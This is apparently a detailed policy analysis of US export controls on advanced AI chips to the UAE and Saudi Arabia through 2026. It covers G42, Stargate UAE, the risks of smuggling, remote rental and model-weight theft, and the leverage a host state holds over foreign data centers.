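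Companies that met strict security standards could have exceeded the basic limit. A local company such as G42 could have applied to import the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company could have put up to 7 percent of its AI computing in any one of these countries.

Stargate UAE as planned would have exceeded those limits. Epoch AI expects its first 200 MW to equal 253,000 H100s, which is five times the basic limit, though G42 could have imported that many under the higher limit. The full gigawatt would equal about 2 million H100s, six times the higher limit. An American cloud company could have placed 1 GW in the UAE only if it had more than 14 GW in total.

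The rule formally took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. The Trump administration withdrew it on May 13, the day the president landed in Riyadh, by announcing that BIS would not enforce it. Some of the rule's text remains in the regulations. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the regulations still contain a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, but BIS enforces it only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China. A future administration could probably widen enforcement without writing a new rule.

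The withdrawal removed the limits on quantity, but the 2023 controls still required a license. The Gulf companies therefore had a political agreement but no permission to import the chips.

### Six months of negotiation

The draft agreement of May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. One-fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE, according to Fortune (2025). Phenomenal World reports that all 500,000 were for G42 and describes them as H100s, an older chip. Fortune's split is more plausible because it fits the order in which licenses were later issued.

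American companies received licenses first. In October 2025, the US government approved exports worth billions of dollars to companies such as Oracle but left out G42, which was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 argued that its security measures were sufficient for it to own the chips as well as house them.

The US approved chip exports to G42 and Humain on November 19. Each company could buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements," according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). In May, Saudi Arabia had expected 18,000, just over half that amount.

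The approvals were small compared with the plans. A gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, so the 35,000 approved chips would use about 70 MW. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit with two processors, and if the approval counted those units, it would cover about 140 MW. Oracle's licenses could have supplied the rest of the 200 MW.

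The Middle East Institute memo argues that Washington should set a fixed timetable for deliveries, because chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out. The wait probably did little harm in Abu Dhabi, because the first buildings were not finished until about a year after the approval, and chips delivered before then would have lost value in storage.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS ended the license requirement for the main companies on the campus. It moved the UAE out of the missile-technology group and into a group of favored countries that includes South Korea and India. That change alone would have exempted every buyer in the UAE except those with Chinese parent companies, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients.

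| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the military | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Ends on April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
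| Other companies | No | May apply for a license or ask to join the list |

The list includes OpenAI, Oracle and all five companies that were negotiating with G42 in 2025. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The company that receives the chips and every company that uses them must be on the list, so Nvidia can't ship chips to G42 without a license if it knows they are for an unlisted tenant. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that approval also doesn't override the separate bans on dangerous uses and users.

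A company that applies to join the list can expect a decision within 30 days from the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses, have no stated role. BIS expects only about 50 fewer license applications a year, but a single application for AI chips can be worth billions of dollars.

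G42 can keep its exemption by becoming a US company before the deadline. The rule doesn't define "US company," so incorporating in Delaware might be enough, though a strict reading would require American control. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will own most of G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. TNW reports that the options under discussion include creating a new company in the United States.

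If the exemption ends, G42 can keep the chips it already has and apply for permission to buy more. The deadline matters mostly for the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE, which will probably need its chips in 2027 and 2028. G42 could order them early, but they would lose value before the buildings were ready. OpenAI or Oracle could buy them instead, without a license or a deadline, but they would then have to raise the money themselves, which would remove one of the main attractions of building in Abu Dhabi.

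The distinction between owner and operator therefore matters less for security policy than it did in 2025. The draft agreement would have given American companies four-fifths of the chips, and Washington licensed their chips before G42's. For now, the July rule treats a chip that G42 owns and rents to OpenAI the same as one that OpenAI owns. It also lets G42 and Core42 buy chips for their own use without an American operator.

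Humain remains under the older system. Its 27,000 planned chips would fit within the November 2025 approval if they are GB300s, but the 600,000 it hopes to buy would not, apart from those it installs in the United States. Exports may also become politically harder. After Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honor its Gulf contracts but check more carefully how customers used the chips. Members of Congress have renewed their push for tighter chip controls.

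### Which conditions are public

The government has published the names of the approved companies, the date G42's exemption ends, and the general rules on who may receive chips. It has said much less about how a Gulf data center must protect the chips. For the November 2025 approvals, the public knows little about the requirements except that they are described as rigorous. They could cover guards, cybersecurity, staff background checks or inspections, but outsiders can't tell which of these apply or how strict they are.

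In the Middle East Institute memo, the analyst Mohammed Soliman, who supports the exports, asks the Commerce Department to publish the requirements so that companies know what to build. Publication would also let critics judge whether the standards are adequate. American law normally keeps license applications and their terms confidential, but the commerce secretary can release information in the national interest. The department could also publish a general standard without disclosing any company's license.

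Some details have come out through officials and companies:

- G42 has built a "Regulated Technology Environment" to hold American chips under special controls, and the State Department acknowledged in April 2026 that it was already operating, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).
- G42 agreed to give American officials a "common operating picture," a monitoring system that would let them check who was using its clusters, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress in February 2026.
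- Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how it uses Microsoft's technology, under an agreement from 2024.

The monitoring system may not be running yet. In its April statement, the State Department wrote only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, a weaker claim than Helberg had made two months earlier.

The July rule makes these arrangements more important. BIS usually attaches security conditions to a license, so when a company no longer needs a license, BIS has to impose conditions in some other way. The rule sets no security standard for data centers, so any such standard for new shipments must come from the agreement between the two governments or from G42's promises.

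### What each side gave

G42 began reducing its Chinese ties before the Trump administration took office. In December 2023 it said it would phase out hardware from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that had supplied some of G42's servers, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

The separation was incomplete. According to Phenomenal World, G42's stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, went to Lunate, an investment firm also linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, and the UAE continued to work with China on mobile networks, drones and military technology. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its own Chinese ties. Both accounts can be true, because G42's promise doesn't bind the rest of the Emirati state.

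The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Under the May 2025 agreement, it is to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and it reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). At Epoch AI's typical total cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, matching the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost $220 billion, or about 16 percent of the $1.4 trillion pledge.

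The benefit to the United States depends on how much of that money would have come anyway, since Gulf wealth funds have invested heavily in American companies for decades. It also depends on whether the money adds computing power. MGX joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for $40 billion. Buying existing data centers doesn't itself add computing power, although Aligned is now considering borrowing up to $50 billion to expand. A matching requirement would benefit the United States more if it counted only new capacity.

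Saudi Arabia pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States but has kept more visible links to Chinese technology. Saudi Aramco has installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centers in Dammam. Another state company has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to manufacture servers.

In return, the Gulf states got more than chips. The July rule also eased the UAE's access to military equipment, satellites and drone technology. Approved Emirati companies will face fewer mandatory filings when they invest in American businesses, according to Egan and colleagues. The timing had much to do with the Iran war. BIS cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's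 Iran strategy.

Rewarding an ally is a legitimate reason to change trade rules, but a country can be a good ally without being able to protect advanced chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data center secure.

### Would the Gulf buy from Huawei instead?

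Supporters argue that if Washington blocks American chip sales to the Gulf, China will sell its own chips there. Huawei would gain customers and money for research, and developers across the region would learn to write software for its chips. Soliman adds that clear American standards would encourage countries in Africa and South Asia to choose American technology. American companies would also earn revenue from sales to the Gulf.

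Critics reply that China can't make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 80 percent of an H100's speed, so 200,000 of them would have equaled about 160,000 H100s, which is less computing power than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would provide.

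Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026. If Huawei made them all and sent them all to Abu Dhabi, they would provide as much computing power as 480,000 H100s, about a quarter of what Epoch AI expects at the full gigawatt. They would also use more electricity for the same work.

Signs from 2026 also suggest that China does not have many AI chips to spare. According to TNW, American officials worried that Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries, a route BIS addressed in its May guidance. Chinese companies would have less reason to do this if Huawei could supply all they needed. TNW also reports that Beijing has been considering export controls on its own chips and models, which it would have less reason to do if China had plenty of chips to spare. Neither fact measures how many chips China exports.

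When G42 wanted to depend less on Nvidia in 2025, the other suppliers it considered were AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which are also American. Its dealings with Washington gave it a strong reason to avoid Huawei, so this doesn't prove that it would never return to Huawei. But a company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips within a few years can currently get them only from American suppliers.

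The threat of a gigawatt campus in the Gulf running on Huawei chips is therefore weak for now. Supporters have a better case in the longer term, because Chinese production is growing and a country that has built its data centers and software around Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch. Huawei could also win smaller orders, such as systems for a government ministry, without supplying a whole campus.

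Selling American chips to the Gulf does less to keep out Chinese AI models than to keep out Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's models run on Nvidia chips, and anyone can download the open ones. A Gulf company could buy all its hardware from the United States and still run Chinese models on it.

### Emirati money and the Trump family's crypto business

Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, is also linked to investments that benefit the president's family. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoun's representatives had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, lead the cryptocurrency company.

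In a second deal, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. It paid with USD1, a World Liberty Financial digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a token can invest the dollars behind it and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the tokens.

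The New York Times examined the chip agreement and the Binance deal together in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in exchange for the other. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later counted at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty investment, and wrote that these actions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told The Wall Street Journal that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

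The White House denies any conflict of interest. Helberg rejected the accusation at the February hearing, saying the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway because the United States wants to export AI chips and would have approved the sales. No court or regulator has found that anyone acted improperly.

Helberg's explanation fits much of the record. Humain, a Saudi company, received the same approval as G42 on the same day, although the reported stake in World Liberty was Emirati. The administration also had strategic reasons to help the UAE during the Iran war. The sentence about MGX in the July rule is harder to explain as general policy, because in it the administration promises a favorable review to one named company, which had recently done business with the president's family. MGX still needs a license, but applicants don't normally get such a promise in advance.

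The investments make the decisions harder to trust, even if there was no corrupt bargain. Officials had to judge whether G42 could protect the chips while the man who controls the company was reportedly a business partner of the president's family. Because the security requirements are mostly secret, outsiders cannot check whether G42 met the same standard as anyone else.

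## Chip diversion, remote use and theft of models

China could benefit from a Gulf data center if smugglers took the chips, if a Chinese company rented them, or if spies copied the models stored there. Prosecutors have documented a good deal of chip smuggling, but no public case involves chips going from a licensed Gulf data center to China. Renting is easier than smuggling, and it was generally legal until November 2026. If the same American company ran a Gulf site and an American one, the Gulf site would be clearly riskier only for model theft, because local staff and the host country's intelligence services can get close to the machines.

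### Smuggling chips

Diversion is the movement of licensed chips to a buyer or country that the license does not allow. Usually, middlemen buy the chips through a shell company and resell them in China at a markup, after which no American supplier can monitor or withdraw them. The newest chips are the most attractive to divert, because the US government now considers applications to sell some older ones to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200.

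G42 itself has little reason to smuggle chips. It needs hundreds of thousands more from American suppliers and could lose access to all of them if the US government caught it reselling a few thousand. An employee, a reseller or a shipping agent would have less to lose by diverting chips.

Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. The Nvidia GB300 systems for Stargate UAE come in liquid-cooled racks that each hold 72 chips and weigh about 1.4 metric tons. A thief could remove a tray of four chips, but the tray needs the rack's power, cooling and network switches.

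The first 200 MW should power roughly 100,000 chips in about 1,400 racks. Stealing 1 percent of the chips would mean removing 14 racks, which would take trucks, forklifts and a buyer with a suitable building. The missing racks would be obvious.

Chips are easier to smuggle before they are installed, because a false order or a container rerouted at a port leaves no chips missing from a data center. This is a bigger concern in the UAE than in most countries because Dubai is a major hub for re-exports. The Federal Register notice of the July rule says that BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from exploiting the country's ports and favorable trade status.

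### What inspections can detect

An inspector who counts the racks at a site will notice if many are missing, but a smuggler could hide the loss by leaving older or empty servers in their place. A better check compares serial numbers read from running chips with the shipping records.

Chips removed for repair need the same attention. If 5 percent of the chips in the first 200 MW failed each year, about 5,000 would leave the racks for legitimate reasons, several times as many as in some smuggling cases. The operator would have to account for each one until someone repaired or destroyed it.

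Location verification can cover the time between visits. A trusted server near the data center sends a chip a coded question, and the chip replies using a secret key built into it. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 km away. A reply from Shanghai, about 6,400 km from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 64 milliseconds, and a smuggler couldn't shorten that. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software, but customers don't have to install it. A chip that stops replying may just be broken or switched off, so someone still has to check in person.

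Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location tracking could manage the smuggling risk "pretty well." But these measures need enough inspectors, and *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the budget of the agency policing the trade is only a fraction of the trade's value.

### The smuggling cases

According to Dennis, four American federal cases since 2025 describe much the same use of shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Buyers there seek the chips openly, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes interviews with middlemen, users and repair shops that salvage parts from banned chips.

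More reports came in the second half of 2026:

- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure."
- In October, banned B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.
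- The same month, American officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.
- In November, attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company with reported chip deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

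The Taiwanese case would involve about 1,040 chips, since a B300 server normally holds eight. That is about 1 percent of what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should hold. Megaspeed's $12 billion in purchases was far larger, enough to buy chips for about 400 MW at Epoch AI's typical hardware price. It is still unproven how many of those chips, if any, reached China.

None of these cases is known to involve G42, Humain or a Gulf data center. However, the UAE has been named as a transit country. In January 2025, Reuters cited a source who said that organized smuggling had been traced to several countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. That claim concerned traders, and Reuters did not link it to the companies now building the campuses. The licensed sites' clean record is encouraging but short, because G42 and Humain got their first large approvals only in November 2025.

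### Renting chips without receiving them

A company in Shanghai can use chips in Abu Dhabi without owning any. It opens an account with a cloud provider, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore, uploads its code and training data, pays by the hour, and then downloads the trained model's weights. An inspector would still find every chip in place. The company gets nearly everything it would get from smuggled chips, though the provider can cut off its access.

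Chinese companies have rented computing power in countries outside the Gulf. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle, which is to help operate Stargate UAE. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers and trained a model there. No public report shows a Chinese company doing the same at one of the new Gulf sites.

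Such rentals were generally legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An American company needed a license to ship a controlled chip to a Chinese customer, but that customer could rent remote use of one in a Malaysian data center.

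Since November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, and to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule doesn't ban renting to these companies, because BIS will decide each application on its merits.

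Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the license requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. An operator can't avoid it by spreading the work across linked sites. Data centers that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the computing power planned for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, their total was about three times the threshold.

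A Chinese company could still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. With 760 H100s, a company could repeat that run in about five months. Frontier runs are now far larger, so the limit should prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site. It would be less effective against a company that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected providers.

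The rule also adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their diversion risk. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and all UAE buyers outside the approved list already needed licenses, so the absence of Gulf states from the new list does not mean that BIS considers the Gulf safe.

The new rule also applies to the companies on that list, because their approval does not exempt them from controls on uses and users such as this one. G42 can therefore receive chips for its own approved work without a license, but it would need one to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

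The UAE has another reason to enforce the rule. BIS says it may downgrade the trade status of countries that tolerate evasion, and the UAE gained its favored status only in July. How strictly BIS will act is hard to predict. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which a Council on Foreign Relations fellow called unprecedented.

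### Screening customers

The new limit works only if data center operators know who their customers are. A careful operator checks a customer's registration, traces its owners up to the final parent company, and asks what it plans to run. The operator then watches for changes, such as a small software firm suddenly asking for 5,000 chips. Banks do similar checks to catch money laundering.

Shell companies are the main weakness in customer checks. Egan cites TSMC, which made large numbers of AI chips that went to Huawei because the company that ordered them did not disclose its connection to Huawei. If the world's leading chipmaker could miss this, a new cloud company in Riyadh could too. Egan also warns that American officials will find it harder to judge whether the checks are adequate once another country is responsible for them.

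According to the Federal Register, a company exporting certain chips to China under BIS's January policy must list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. A similar list for Gulf data centers would make reporting stricter and give inspectors names to investigate. G42's promised monitoring system might work even better if it shows the real customer behind each account.

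The November rule's exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, makes screening harder. Chinese companies can rent as many chips as they like for these systems, but the same chips can train a language model. A provider that can't see a customer's data would have to infer what the chips are being used for from signs such as how long they run at full load and how much data they exchange.

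Humain has said that it will not build on Chinese technology. This promise covers suppliers and would keep Huawei servers out of the company's data centers. A Chinese company could still rent Humain's Nvidia chips if the contract and American law allowed it. To settle whether it would accept Chinese customers, Humain would have to publish a rule that covers foreign subsidiaries and companies that resell computing time.

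The risk also depends on whether a site serves one tenant or many customers. OpenAI is the tenant at Stargate UAE, so a Chinese company could rent chips there only if OpenAI or Oracle gave up some of the space. Core42 and Humain plan to rent computing power to many customers, so screening customers is more important at their sites.

### Stealing model weights

Stealing a model's weights can save the thief a training bill of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The thief can also strip out the model's safety training and look for ways to attack the original. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Foreign intelligence services have the motive and skill to steal weights, and an insider could help them by sharing a password or leaving a door unlocked. Brookings also warns of sabotage and of secret access that would let someone watch or manipulate a model without taking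 it.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about nine days, which gives security staff more time to notice. This is why Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limits outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

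An attacker with physical access to a server could try to steal a model's weights without going through the network. Encryption protects weights on disks and cables, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who can open the server, as technicians routinely do, might attach a device to its memory or swap a component during a repair. Newer processors encrypt their memory too, but in October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that requires opening the server and that extracted secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

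Local employees therefore matter even when an American company runs the software. A technician in Abu Dhabi may depend on the state for a residence permit or have relatives who do. The landlord is also close to the security services through Sheikh Tahnoun. The state has experience with hacking. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had hired former American intelligence operatives for a surveillance unit called Project Raven.

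The UAE also has a good reason not to steal model weights. If OpenAI caught it doing so, the UAE could lose its main tenant and its chip supply. An intelligence service might still take the risk if it expected to go undetected, and OpenAI could not get a stolen copy back.

The leading American companies have promised to protect their model weights, mostly in general terms. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach an authorized chip. Anthropic requires two people to approve certain kinds of access. None of these commitments was written specifically for data centers owned by a foreign state's company.

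G42's main commitment is the controlled environment it has built for American chips. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* reports that G42's agreement with Microsoft also includes a binding security framework, which the companies developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who visited one data center in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief that its controls were robust in many ways and that many such sites barred Chinese nationals from entering. However, such a ban would not stop an employee of another nationality who had been recruited as a spy.

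No one has publicly documented a theft of model weights from a Gulf data center. This is weak evidence of safety, because the largest site is not yet running and a successful spy would leave few traces.

### G42's ties to Chinese companies

American officials distrusted G42 well before the current projects. The company had built its data centers with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm, 42XFund, held about $100 million of ByteDance shares, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026).

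The most serious accusation became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had given Huawei technology that later improved China's PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. G42 called the accusation "false and defamatory." Mattone reports that the Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it. Outsiders can't judge the assessment without seeing the evidence behind it.

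In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether G42 could be trusted, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Working under diplomatic cover, Gannon examined the company's leaders, security practices and Chinese partners. He later helped convey to Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. G42 then promised to drop Huawei. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. During 2024, G42 also removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese holdings.

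Accounts of the CIA inquiry suggest that it went fairly well for G42. The Jerusalem Post writes that the inquiry eased suspicions. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times goes further. Its article *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) says that American intelligence could not confirm any dealings beyond ordinary business, and that G42 got its export approval after replacing Chinese equipment with Cisco's. Global Times was arguing that American security concerns are a pretext, and it relied on the same Wall Street Journal article, so it does not independently confirm the result.

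The newest evidence suggests that G42 has cut most of its direct ties to China, but the UAE and the people around the company have not. G42 transferred its ByteDance stake to Lunate, which is also linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. The transfer therefore did not clearly end the sheikh's connection to ByteDance, a Chinese company that would be an obvious customer for rented chips.

Chinese technology is also common across the region. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers and telecom networks in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and existing Chinese systems were still running in June 2026, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Chinese companies therefore have local offices, engineers and customers, which would help anyone trying to recruit an employee or set up a front company. Their presence does not give China access to an American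 cluster, and encryption should protect traffic that crosses a Huawei network.

### The same operator in Abu Dhabi and Texas

The table below assumes that the same American company operates a site in Texas and one in Abu Dhabi, where it rents the building from G42. Comparing a Microsoft site in Texas with a site run by G42 would mix the effect of the location with the effect of the operator.

| Risk | Texas | Abu Dhabi |
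|---|---|---|
| Moving installed racks | Difficult, and American police can investigate | Equally difficult, but inspectors need Emirati cooperation |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Not covered by the November rule | License required above the threshold |
| Hacking over the network | Depends mainly on the operator | Depends mainly on the operator |
| Insiders with physical access | Employees subject to American law | Some may work for the landlord or depend on the state |
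| Host intelligence service | American | Emirati, with a close link to the landlord |

The law on remote use is now stricter for data centers in Abu Dhabi than for those in the United States. The November rule covers exports and foreign data centers, so a Chinese company can still rent a large cluster in Texas without the license that rule requires, if the provider accepts its business. Chips can also be diverted from American sites. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A small, little-known cloud company in California may be a greater diversion risk than a closely watched campus in Abu Dhabi.

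American sites are not safe from theft either. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, concluded that companies could not yet reliably stop the most capable states from stealing weights, wherever the weights were stored.

Still, a Gulf site gives a second government a chance to gain physical access to the machines, apart from any legal demand it might make. An American operator can reduce this risk by employing its own guards and technicians, but G42 owns the building and controls maintenance of its power and cooling.

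The extra risk is probably acceptable for models already on sale, since their value falls quickly as newer ones appear. It is harder to justify for an unreleased frontier model, because OpenAI could serve its customers from Abu Dhabi without storing such a model there.

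## Legal control and dependence on the host state

A Gulf government can lawfully put pressure on an American AI company by demanding data from a data center on its territory, raising the center's electricity price or shutting the center down. Washington can respond by withholding new chips, which the site will need within three to five years. At the present scale, a shutdown would probably hurt the host state more than a large American developer. That would change if a developer kept a fifth of its computing in the Gulf.

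### What the host government can do

Host governments may have lawful access powers, which let them compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings points out that even close allies' lawful access laws can conflict with American interests.

The UAE's 2021 data protection law does little to restrain the security services, because it exempts government data and personal data that security and judicial authorities hold. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have financial free zones with their own commercial law, based on English law, and companies can agree in a contract to settle disputes in the zones' courts. But federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, so a favorable contract wouldn't protect an employee who refused a police order.

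The UAE made a threat of this kind in 2010 against Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, whose encrypted messages passed through servers abroad. The telecoms regulator announced it would suspend BlackBerry email, messaging and web browsing on October 11. Three days before the deadline, it withdrew the threat and said the service now complied with its rules, but neither side explained what had changed.

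Electricity terms are easier to change than criminal law. If the Saudi government raised its cloud tariff from 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to the American average of 9 cents, a tenant drawing 1 GW all year would pay another $368 million. A fixed-price contract would help, but the state that signed it could also change the law. A ministry could also be slow to renew the residence permits that foreign engineers need, leaving a site short of technicians. A gigawatt site has roughly 500,000 chips, and if 5 percent of them failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 480 every week.

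Both countries' basic laws allow the state to take private property in the public interest if it pays fair compensation. The United States has no investment treaty with either country, so an American company's right to international arbitration would depend mostly on its contract. In the 1970s the Gulf states took over their oil industries in stages. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners between 1973 and 1980, while Abu Dhabi took 60 percent of its main onshore concession and left the rest to foreign companies.

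The state would have less to seize at Stargate UAE, because G42 probably already owns the buildings and chips. A seizure would mainly take away OpenAI's right to use them. The state also has a say in that use without exercising any of these powers, because the American and Emirati governments are to jointly oversee access to the campus's computing, according to Gulf Business' *Phase 1 of new UAE-US 5GW AI campus launches in Abu Dhabi*.

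### Data embassies and the law that governs model weights

A data embassy is a data center, or a separate part of one, where another country's law applies. Estonia, for example, keeps backup copies of government records in one in Luxembourg. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three types of hub:

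- A private hub would hold a foreign government's own data under that government's law, and its staff would have immunities like those of diplomats.
- An extended hub would let an outside operator, such as a technology company, work under its home country's law. It is less clear whether its staff would have the same immunities.
- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider host foreign customers' data under the law of the customers' country. That country's courts could issue binding orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them.

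An extended hub would suit an American AI developer best, but as of May 2026 Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft law that would allow one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The draft would also let the Council of Ministers end any hub arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons, the law's provisions would continue to apply for at least 120 days afterward so that customers could move. A developer could copy all its files out of the country in that time, but it would need about two years to replace the data center.

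The UAE and G42 announced a similar plan in January 2026, a "Digital Embassies" framework in which two governments agree in advance whose law applies, according to The National (2026). G42 describes this as making jurisdiction "portable." It is offering the service to foreign governments as insurance against disasters and cyberattacks, and as a cheaper option where land and energy cost more, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). No public agreement applies the framework to OpenAI's models.

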